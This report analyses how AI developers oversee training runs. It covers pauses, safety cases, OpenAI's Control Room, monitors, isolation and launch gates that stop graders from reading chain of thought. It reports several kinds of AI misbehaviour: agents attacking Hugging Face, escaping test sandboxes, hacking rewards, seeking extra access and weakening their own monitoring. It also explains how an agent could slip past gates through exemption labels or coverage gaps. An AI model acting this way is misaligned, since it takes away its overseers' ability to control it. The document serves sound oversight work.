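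Readers of a public report have even less evidence to judge by. Redwood Research found OpenAI's analysis very reasonable if it gave the company the benefit of the doubt on whatever was missing, but "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed that OpenAI had reported only the favourable evidence. OpenAI added information to answer Redwood's most important questions, but did not disclose how much reinforcement learning it had done. That figure is commercially sensitive, and Redwood needed it to judge whether a weak effect could have accumulated.

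For a fair comparison, each developer would have to apply the same test to every training run and publish how many runs it tested and how many failed. An outside reviewer could then plant a few breaches to see whether the test detected them.

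## Rules AI developers now set for starting and continuing a run

OpenAI published several new sets of rules for its training runs in the second half of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Published rules show what a company intends, but the runs it has stopped, the faults its checks have found and tests by outsiders are better evidence of what it does. The two can differ, as when Anthropic described in February how it meant to treat its models' reasoning while its code did something else.

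### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for skill at cyberattacks. Engineers used the pause to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring to more runs. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence of how its models behaved.

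OpenAI's pause delayed valuable work, so it is better evidence of commitment than a written policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also covered the pause, but relied on OpenAI's own statements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

The August announcement also included a rule for stopping a run. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or piece of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively that the alert is false within another 30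 minutes, they are "expected to pause the activity".

This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on continuing the run, because staff who are still unsure after half an hour should stop it. But the run continues if nobody acts. The people paged may be asleep, and those from the research team may want the alert to be false because a pause would delay their own work. Even if everyone meets the targets, a run could continue for an hour after the system first detects a problem.

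### A written case before the run continues

OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, meaning one that trains a model among the most capable. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

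*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a traditional safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A model in training keeps changing, so evidence that a developer collects before the run may no longer describe the model a few weeks later. The developer therefore has to renew the case as the run proceeds, because a case written only at the start would offer little protection against a habit that the model learns halfway through.

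According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary of the guidelines on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case should cover training, isolation and monitoring. For training, the team has to show how it looks for faulty RL environments and adjusts its graders, and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For isolation, it has to show several layers of protection and continuous attempts to break them. For monitoring, it needs a system that catches known kinds of misbehaviour and sets a deadline for responding to each high-priority alert.

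Someone else then writes a dissent report, which describes any weaknesses in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply to this report. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

The dissent report may matter more than the number of vetoes. If three reviewers each independently had a 50 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5 per cent of the time. But in practice all three read the same case, so they could all miss a problem it leaves out, as NASA's senior reviewers missed the danger from the O-rings. A dissenter who can examine the run directly gives reviewers a second source of information, provided the training team does not choose the dissenter.

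OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and wants their performance reviews to reflect this. That gives them a reason to care about safety work that might otherwise only slow them down, but it could also tempt them to play down an incident. The guidelines partly address this by calling for every transcript from RL, evaluations and internal use of agents to be stored in a form that nobody can alter. Auditors should also have enough access to check the claims in the safety case.

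Two further provisions deal with faults that affect many runs. A developer should have a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on a safety case if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate that case, such as a new security flaw. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a developer should also be able to trace everything it has used a misaligned model for, such as generating training data or scoring other models. It could then find which later models a fault had reached, much as investigators traced Dugway's anthrax.

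OpenAI was still implementing these guidelines when it published them. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had announced another pause in training its latest models earlier the same day, after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The second pause shows that OpenAI was still willing to stop training, but it is not evidence that the safety-case process works.

### From a pause that staff order to one the system imposes

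Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline. In August, the run would have continued if staff were asleep or distracted and didn't respond.

But acknowledging an alert is much easier than resolving it. A tired engineer could acknowledge every alert within seconds without investigating any, much as doctors click through prescribing warnings. Once someone acknowledges an alert, the developer again depends on people to decide whether to pause the run. A stricter design would let the run continue only after somebody had recorded why the alert was false.

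One reason to worry about leaving the decision to stop a model to people is that an alert at OpenAI failed to produce the expected stop, according to Olivier (2026) in the French technology site Journal du Geek (*Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus*). OpenAI later introduced a new system for stopping its models, Control Room, in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks the jobs in which models produce output for research, including their attempts during training. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

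According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and either raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on how serious the problem looks. To pause a job, the monitor sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. A pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of each permission. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

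Under the August targets, an alert could take half an hour to appear and staff could take another half hour to judge it. Most of the time saved comes from letting the monitor pause the job itself, which removes the second half hour. If staff still have to make the decision, cutting off the model in 35 seconds makes little difference to an hour-long process.

Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. Researchers then cannot work until somebody repairs it, so they notice the failure, whereas a fault in an ordinary monitor can last for months because it doesn't interrupt research. These interruptions would also give researchers a reason to build a way around Control Room, so OpenAI would need to watch for models running outside it.

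A fast stop still depends on detecting the problem. Control Room can end a run when a monitor detects an attack, but that monitor may have nothing to flag if the run's grader is reading the chain of thought unnoticed.

### Monitoring and isolation under test

Outside evidence is useful for checking OpenAI's accounts of its own monitoring. In August OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use of its most capable models and on frontier RL runs, but had not covered every run that used tools. Rein and Kaufman, the outside researchers who tested the system, found that it was not monitoring RL runs when they began testing in July. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI was describing its priorities or an earlier arrangement. Rein and Kaufman's finding is more specific, and they had less reason than OpenAI to present the system favorably.

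OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to generate the monitored output, so a developer that spends $1 million on generating attempts would need about $200,000 more to monitor them. By Rasmussen's reasoning, people under pressure to save money will be tempted to trim a cost of that size, particularly if months pass without a serious alert.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the layers on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, and audits current activity. These tests check whether the monitoring catches misbehaviour when it is on, but not whether it is on in every run.

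To improve isolation, OpenAI has moved towards training its most capable models entirely offline. It used its strongest models to attack the new arrangements, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are good evidence that the tests were serious. By 23 October, when it published them, OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

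In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought together the safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that the system automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. An automatic stop suits this case because false alarms should be rare.

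OpenAI also uses training monitors to judge whether a model behaves as intended. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three methods for this, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. If monitoring missed the riskiest runs, OpenAI would therefore lose the chance to stop them and might also judge the model too favourably.

### Anthropic's checks before and during training

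Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos Preview is mostly evidence of practice, because it describes checks the company ran on one model. Besides their main review of environments before training, staff searched for any that might reward a model for seeking power. They checked whether a task encouraged the model to pursue goals in the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help it score well. No environment scored highly on these criteria, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing worrying.

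Anthropic writes of the main review, "We have not quantified the effectiveness of this evaluation pipeline". The number of faults it fixed does not measure its effectiveness, since a review that finds 50 faults might have missed five or 500. Anthropic could get a rough estimate by having two people review the same environments separately. Suppose one found 40 faults, the other found 30, and 20 were the same. The second person would have found half of the faults that the first found. If that person also found half of all the faults, the total would be about 60, of which the pair had found 50. The true total would probably be higher, because some faults are hard for anyone to find.

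Anthropic monitors the model's attempts at tasks during training and uses the same tools to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning. When monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic found some reward hacking and some cases where the model tried to gain more access when it met an obstacle. It saw no clear deception unrelated to finishing the task.

Anthropic's report lists monitoring during training, which is an automated check, under "asynchronous monitoring". It lists isolation, which the infrastructure enforces, under "blocking interventions". OpenAI's monitors now both check and block, since they can pause a run themselves.

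OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in August about whether their safeguards were good enough to continue. Just before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that developers following the safeguards in its new 186-page report would not need to pause work on its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. That argument depends on how well Anthropic follows its own safeguards, and Axios notes that the company had accidentally given models internet access during tests in which they should have had none.

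### Other developers and outside auditors

Google DeepMind's published policy focuses more on dangerous levels of capability than on the launch of individual runs. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes its rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found a similar approach across leading developers, which typically test models during training, before deployment and afterwards, and set conditions for halting development if their protections are inadequate. Testing every few months can show that a model needs stricter precautions, but not whether a particular run had them in place.

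On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure. To measure compliance, an auditor would need a complete list of runs and permission to choose which ones to examine.

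### Which rules reach small experiments

Most of these rules depend on how capable the model is or on what it can do during the run, not on how long the run lasts.

| Safeguard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring requirement, August | RL runs and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model older than Astra |
| OpenAI's reported monitoring, October | Every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra |
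| OpenAI's strictest isolation | Work involving Astra or specialised cyber models, and all other cyber-related work |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Frontier RL runs |
| Control Room | All frontier research jobs, with an extension to other research under way |
| Anthropic's environment review | The environments that Anthropic used to train a model |

An hour-long experiment on Astra therefore needs monitoring and strict isolation, while a month of training on a much weaker model may need neither. This is reasonable for isolation, because the danger depends on the model's abilities. OpenAI also seems to have applied its new requirements to some small runs. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted its largest one in August.

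OpenAI's August monitoring rule included runs that use tools on models at the level of Sol, but its October statement of what it monitors starts at the higher level of Astra. OpenAI may be monitoring the weaker models too, so the October statement does not prove that it relaxed the rule. An auditor could settle the question by counting how many Sol-level runs since August have monitoring records.

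A capability threshold works less well for faults that pass from one model to another. A model below the threshold may still generate examples for training a stronger one. A model that starts a run below the threshold may also finish above it as its abilities grow. A developer can deal with both problems by testing models at intervals and applying the stricter rules to any run whose output will help train a frontier model.

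OpenAI's broader policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is even less likely to cover a small experiment. It applies to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight, so most of the disposable models that researchers train to compare two settings would fall outside it.

OpenAI also could not simply extend its safety cases to every run. With 5,000 runs a year and 250 working days, each senior reviewer would receive 20 cases a day, which would take five hours even at 15 minutes each. Control Room can cover far more runs because each additional job takes almost none of a reviewer's time.

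## The three approaches applied to one training rule

One training rule is that a reward function must not read the chain of thought. A developer could apply it with a checklist, an automated check or enforcement by infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both broken this rule by accident, so it is a realistic test of the three approaches.

The rule protects only part of what makes a model's reasoning useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring that reasoning. The model has to need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text has to be readable, and it has to reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor has to detect harmful behaviour, and detect more of it than it would from the model's actions alone. Grading the reasoning mainly risks making the text a less accurate record of the computation.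 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Media reports suggest that Astra's design lets it reason more without writing, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A developer could follow the rule on every run and still see a similar decline in monitorability.

### A checklist that asks the researcher to look

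The simplest checklist has one box, "the reward function does not read the chain of thought". A researcher who believes this will tick the box honestly, even if shared code is attaching the reasoning to the grader's input. A better checklist asks for steps that could reveal the fault:

1. List every program and grading model that contributes to the score, including those that shared code calls.
2. Run a few trial attempts and open the exact text that each grader received.
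3. Look for the model's reasoning in that text, including summaries and quotations of it.
4. Record your name and the version of the code you examined.

The second and third steps take most of the time, so they are the ones a busy researcher is most likely to skip.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the reward

Redwood Research suggested an automated check for this rule in its critique of Anthropic. A program picks random attempts and changes the reasoning in each, leaving the task, actions and answer as they were. The reward function then scores both versions. If it has no access to the reasoning, the two scores should differ no more than two scores of the same text. A grading model may score identical text slightly differently each time, so the program also has to run the reward function twice on some unaltered attempts to measure that variation.

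Suppose a grader scores attempts out of ten, and its repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one point. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the average difference over 200 attempts has a margin of error of about 0.2. If the altered reasoning lowers scores by half a point on average, the program will almost certainly detect the drop.

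Weak effects are much harder to find. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research imagines a grader that ignores the reasoning except on 1 per cent of attempts, where the reasoning shifts the score by one point. The average shift is then at most 0.01 points, and the program would need about 80,000 attempts to distinguish that from normal variation. If the developer can fix the grader's randomness, so that identical text always gets an identical score, any difference reveals a fault, and about 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

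The choice of alteration also affects which graders the program can catch. Deleting the reasoning, or replacing it with reasoning from another attempt, should expose a grader that rewards careful thinking. It could miss a grader that responds only to admissions of cheating, because few attempts contain one. The program can solve this by inserting an admission into every attempt it samples, but this works only for content somebody has thought to insert. The program should also check the size of each score difference, not just the average, because an alteration that raises some scores and lowers others may leave the average unchanged.

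This test measures whether the reasoning affects the reward, so a simple program that receives the reasoning and ignores it will pass. This is harmless until somebody replaces the program with a grading model. To detect such access earlier, the developer can put a random string in the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. The search would miss a paraphrase of the reasoning, which the reward comparison might still catch, so it makes sense to use both.

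The program should first run on trial attempts by the starting model, before training begins. If it runs only later, the model will already have learned from faulty scores by the time the program flags them. The program should run again during training, because the mix of tasks and graders may change.

### A restricted route and a gate at launch

Enforcement needs two parts. The first limits which data reaches the reward function. The training software stores each attempt as a record with separate fields for the instruction, reasoning, actions and final answer. A small service copies only the permitted fields and sends them to the reward function, which has no other access to the record. The developer should list the permitted fields rather than the forbidden ones, so that a field added later, such as a summary of the reasoning, is excluded by default.

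The second part is a launch gate that blocks any job that does not use the restricted route. Developers of ordinary software already build gates like this by writing rules as code. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes an open-source program that makes decisions for other software to enforce. The other software sends it structured data about a request and acts on the decision it returns. One team can therefore maintain a rule without editing every program that has to follow it.

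Kubernetes, open-source software that runs jobs across multiple machines, applies such rules when a request arrives. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, some controls alter a request, for example by filling in a missing setting, and others only accept or reject it. The controls that alter requests all finish first, so the others can examine the final version. In AI training, one control could insert the approved grading route into every job, and another could reject the job if something had since overwritten that route.

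A rule can be as short as one line. An example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* limits an application to five copies, and a request for more gets an error message. A rule for training runs could require the grading route to be on an approved list. The person who applies a rule chooses whether a violation blocks the request, shows a warning or is recorded in an audit log.

The software company HashiCorp offers a similar choice. In HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, an "advisory" rule only warns, a "soft mandatory" rule allows an authorised override, and nobody can override a "hard mandatory" rule without removing it. The default is advisory, so a developer who writes a good rule but doesn't change its level ends up with an automated check instead of a hard stop.

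A launch gate checks a job's description, so it cannot detect everything the code will do. It can confirm that the job uses the restricted route, but the route itself must prevent the grader from receiving the reasoning.

### Five thousand runs under each approach

Suppose a laboratory launches 5,000 runs a year, and 200 of them would break the rule if nobody intervened. The percentages in the table are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic, not measurements.

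| Approach | Assumed performance | Faulty runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Researchers perform it on 90 per cent of runs, and it catches 80 per cent of faults | 56 |
| Automated check | It reaches 95 per cent of runs and detects 98 per cent of faults | About 14 |
| Launch gate and restricted route | They cover 99 per cent of runs and stop every fault there | 2 |
| The same gate, out of action for one month | It stops nothing that month, and nobody notices | 18 or 19 |

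The last row describes a gate that fails open, meaning jobs go ahead unchecked when it stops working. If faults are spread evenly over the year, a working gate stops about 16.5 a month, and all of those get through while it is down. On these figures, a gate that fails silently for more than about 22 days a year does worse than the automated check, and after about 100 days it also does worse than the checklist.

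These results depend heavily on some of the assumptions. The assumption that researchers using the checklist notice 80 per cent of faults is generous for faults buried in shared code. If they noticed only 20 per cent of those, 164 faulty runs would remain. The gate's 99 per cent depends on almost everybody using the official launch system. If researchers started a tenth of their runs elsewhere, and those runs were no more likely than others to be faulty, 20 faulty runs would remain, more than with the check.

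The approaches also differ in how much training is lost when they catch a fault. The gate stops a run before it uses any chips, while a check that finds the fault halfway through may force the laboratory to discard days of training. But one alarm from the check may lead the laboratory to repair a shared template, which would save runs that the table does not count.

### How a gate can stop working unnoticed

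Gatekeeper is a Kubernetes gate built on Open Policy Agent. It fails open by default, according to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*. If its server is down or unreachable, requests go through, and a later audit is supposed to find any that broke a rule. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that its developers chose this because they cannot know how reliable each user's system will be. Kubernetes' built-in rules reject a request by default if an error prevents Kubernetes from evaluating them.

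Failing closed can deadlock a cluster. If somebody deletes every machine, Gatekeeper disappears with them, and the cluster can't add a new machine to run Gatekeeper without Gatekeeper's approval. An administrator can break the deadlock by deleting the gate's configuration, but then has to remember to restore it. Running several copies of the gate makes an outage less likely, but copies that share a machine or a power supply can fail together, according to Gatekeeper's documentation.

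Failing closed is usually the better choice for training runs, as it was for OpenAI's Control Room, because researchers soon notice the failure. The developer can apply the gate only to training jobs, so that a failure does not stop engineers from repairing the cluster.

A gate that is running can also fail to enforce its rule. In Kubernetes, a rule has no effect until somebody creates a second object that connects it to the requests it should govern. A rule that relies on a separate list of permitted values can be set up to approve everything if the list is missing. New versions of Kubernetes can add parts to a job's description, and a gate written earlier may not check them. Kubernetes also prevents these built-in rules from governing changes to themselves, to avoid locking administrators out. The gate will not block an edit that weakens it, so a developer has to restrict who can edit the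 rules and record every change.

### Spore strips and deliberately faulty runs

People who run sterilisers have a similar problem, because a machine that reaches the right temperature may still leave microbes alive. CDC's *Best Practices for Sterilization Monitoring in Dental Settings* tells dental staff to check the temperature, pressure and time for every load and to put a colour-changing indicator inside every package. At least once a week, they should also run a spore test, in which they put unusually hardy spores through a normal cycle and check whether any grow. An archived CDC page, *Sterilization*, explains that gauges and colour indicators help detect errors but do not guarantee sterility, while spore tests directly check whether the cycle kills microbes.

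To run the equivalent of a spore test on a launch gate, the developer submits a small job whose grader would receive the model's reasoning. The job goes through the normal launch system, and the gate should block it. A dashboard that shows the gate is running is more like the steriliser's temperature gauge, because it doesn't show whether the gate would block such a job.

*Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes course page from iximiuz Labs, warns that "an untested deny policy is usually an allow policy". It advises testing every gate with one job the gate must reject and one it must accept, since a gate that rejected everything would pass the first test.

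Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* shows how to write sample requests that a rule must allow or refuse. These tests are an easy way to find mistakes in the rule's logic, but they are not enough on their own because they cannot show whether anybody has connected the rule to the launch system. By default, the test command also reports success when it runs no tests, which can happen if somebody misspells a name. The user can set an option that makes the command fail in that case.

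Dental staff are also told to grow a control from the same batch of spores without sterilising it, to confirm that the spores were alive to begin with. A developer should similarly confirm that the planted fault is real, by running the job without the gate in a sealed test system and checking that the reasoning reaches the grader. Otherwise the gate might be refusing the job for an unrelated reason, such as a missing setting, and would let through a job that had the same fault but no missing setting.

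The planted faults should include some that are hard to catch, just as the spores are tougher than ordinary contaminants. One job could openly request a grader that reads the reasoning, which the gate should refuse. Another could use the approved route but have a helper program copy the reasoning into the final answer. The gate would probably accept that job, so it tests whether the automated check catches the fault during the trial run. Unlike steam, software can treat a test differently from real work, so a faulty job should use an ordinary template and account. A "test" label might exempt the job from a rule that real jobs have to meet, or subject it to a rule that they don't.

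CDC's *General Considerations for Biological Indicators in Autoclave Use* (2026), which covers sterilisers for laboratory waste, recommends a spore test at least monthly and after any maintenance or repair. A developer can test far more often because a refused job uses almost no resources. If the gate breaks at a random moment between tests, it stays broken for half the interval on average. With the assumed figures, about eight faulty runs would get through before a monthly test caught the break, two before a weekly test and 0.3 before a daily one. An extra test after every software upgrade would check the gate when it is most likely to have broken.

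Under CDC's dental guidance, staff take a steriliser out of service after a failed test and repeat the test. If the steriliser fails again, they have it repaired or inspected, and it must pass three consecutive tests with full loads before they use it again. Where possible, they also recall items from suspect loads, going back to the last test the steriliser passed. After a failure, a laboratory that tested its gate weekly would need to re-examine about 96 runs, including about four faulty ones, before using their weights or transcripts to train another model.

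### Cost and false alarms

The checklist is easy to introduce, but at ten minutes a run, performing it on 4,500 runs would take 750 hours of researchers' time each year. The automated check mostly uses computing. Scoring 200 sampled attempts twice more adds 400 scorings, which increases the grading in a run of 50,000 attempts by 0.8 per cent. In a short experiment with 1,000 attempts, the same sample would increase it by 40 per cent, so the developer might test the template once instead of testing every copy.

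The check also needs a strict threshold for raising an alarm. If normal variation triggered an alarm in 5 per cent of sound runs, the laboratory would get about 228 false alarms a year and 186 true ones, enough to cause the alert fatigue found in hospitals. If it triggered an alarm in only one sound run in 1,000, there would be about five false alarms a year, but the program would need more samples to detect the same effect.

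Enforcement takes the most work to set up, because engineers have to move every existing environment to the restricted route and keep the gate running continuously. After that, enforcing the rule on each run takes almost no work. Redwood estimated two person-weeks for a process that would catch most faulty environments before training, so moving every environment to a new route could take much longer.

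### New experiments and legitimate exceptions

Researchers regularly invent experiments that nobody foresaw when a rule was written. For example, several copies of a model might work together and send each other messages, some of which are part of the work and some closer to private reasoning. A person with a checklist can ask what a message is for. Someone has to write new code before the automated check can identify which text to alter. A gate that allows only approved fields will block the experiment, which is safe but gives the researcher a reason to launch it somewhere else.

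Some researchers also have good reasons to break the rule. Redwood Research describes experiments in which OpenAI deliberately graded models' reasoning to learn how much grading it takes to change what the models write. Redwood wants more of these experiments, aimed at rare admissions of bad motives. A gate with no exceptions would block them, even though they study the danger it is meant to prevent.

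Google Cloud's system for approving software has an emergency override for such cases, described in *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. A user adds a label to the job's description, and the system runs the job and logs the override, which can also trigger an alert. This is quick and leaves a record, but any job copied from that description would also have the label, so a training gate should store its exceptions elsewhere. The developer should also mark the resulting weights and transcripts so that nobody uses them to build a released model.

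Permission to grant exceptions needs as much protection as the gate itself. Gatekeeper lets administrators exempt part of a cluster by labeling it, so anyone who can add the label can avoid every rule. A second gate therefore checks changes to those labels. This second gate fails closed by default, meaning it blocks a change if it can't check it.

### Cases that need judgement

A program can apply this rule to every run, but only after people decide what counts as reading the reasoning. To save computing, for example, a developer might deduct points for long attempts. If the measured length includes the reasoning, the reward depends on the reasoning's length though not its content, and the reward comparison will raise an alarm whenever an alteration changes that length. Staff could allow this by passing the grader only a word count, or they could decide that the deduction puts unwanted pressure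 on the model to leave things out.

Judgement also matters when a model writes its reasoning in its final answer. The restricted route lets that text through because it is in a permitted field, but a person reading a sample of answers is more likely to notice it.

Reviewing environments takes far more judgement than applying this rule, so a good checklist and an attentive reader may protect more runs there than a strict gate would.

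### When AI agents write the training code

A checklist is weakest when an AI agent prepares and launches the run, because the agent could fill in every box without opening the grader's input. Agents can also launch more runs than people can review.

An agent trying to get a job running may treat the gate's refusal as another bug to fix. It could add an exemption label, edit the list of permitted fields or find another group of machines. It could do this without bad intentions, as happened when OpenAI's coding agents weakened their own monitoring during routine work. The agent's account should therefore have no permission to change the gate, the route, the check or the exceptions.

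With 99 per cent coverage, the gate leaves only two faulty runs if faults fall at random. But an agent that keeps trying until a launch succeeds may find the uncovered 1 per cent and use it repeatedly. Redwood makes a similar point about monitoring, arguing that a more capable model might learn of a small gap and exploit it. Closing the last gap in coverage therefore matters more for runs launched by agents than the table suggests.

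Agents can help with testing, however. A developer could ask one to write hundreds of varied jobs that expose the reasoning, where a person would probably think of only a few. The agent could then submit them in a sealed test system and report which ones the gate accepted.

### Using all three

Enforcement works best for ordinary runs, which researchers copy from a template and launch without much thought. The automated check is most useful for catching faults that the gate's designers did not anticipate, and it can also search runs that finished before the gate existed. The checklist suits rare decisions, such as granting an exception, adding a permitted field, or approving a template or flagship run.

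The gate and the check are much stronger together if they fail independently. In the year with the month-long failure, the check would find about 93 per cent of the 18 or 19 faulty runs that got past the gate, missing one or two. While the gate was broken, the check would find a faulty run about every two days that the gate should have stopped. Staff who recognised this as a sign that the gate had failed could repair it in the first week instead of discovering the problem a month later.

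To be independent, the check needs its own definition of the reasoning field. If both programs use the same definition, both could miss text stored in the wrong field. The check also needs a list of runs that does not come from the official launch system, and a different team should write the check.
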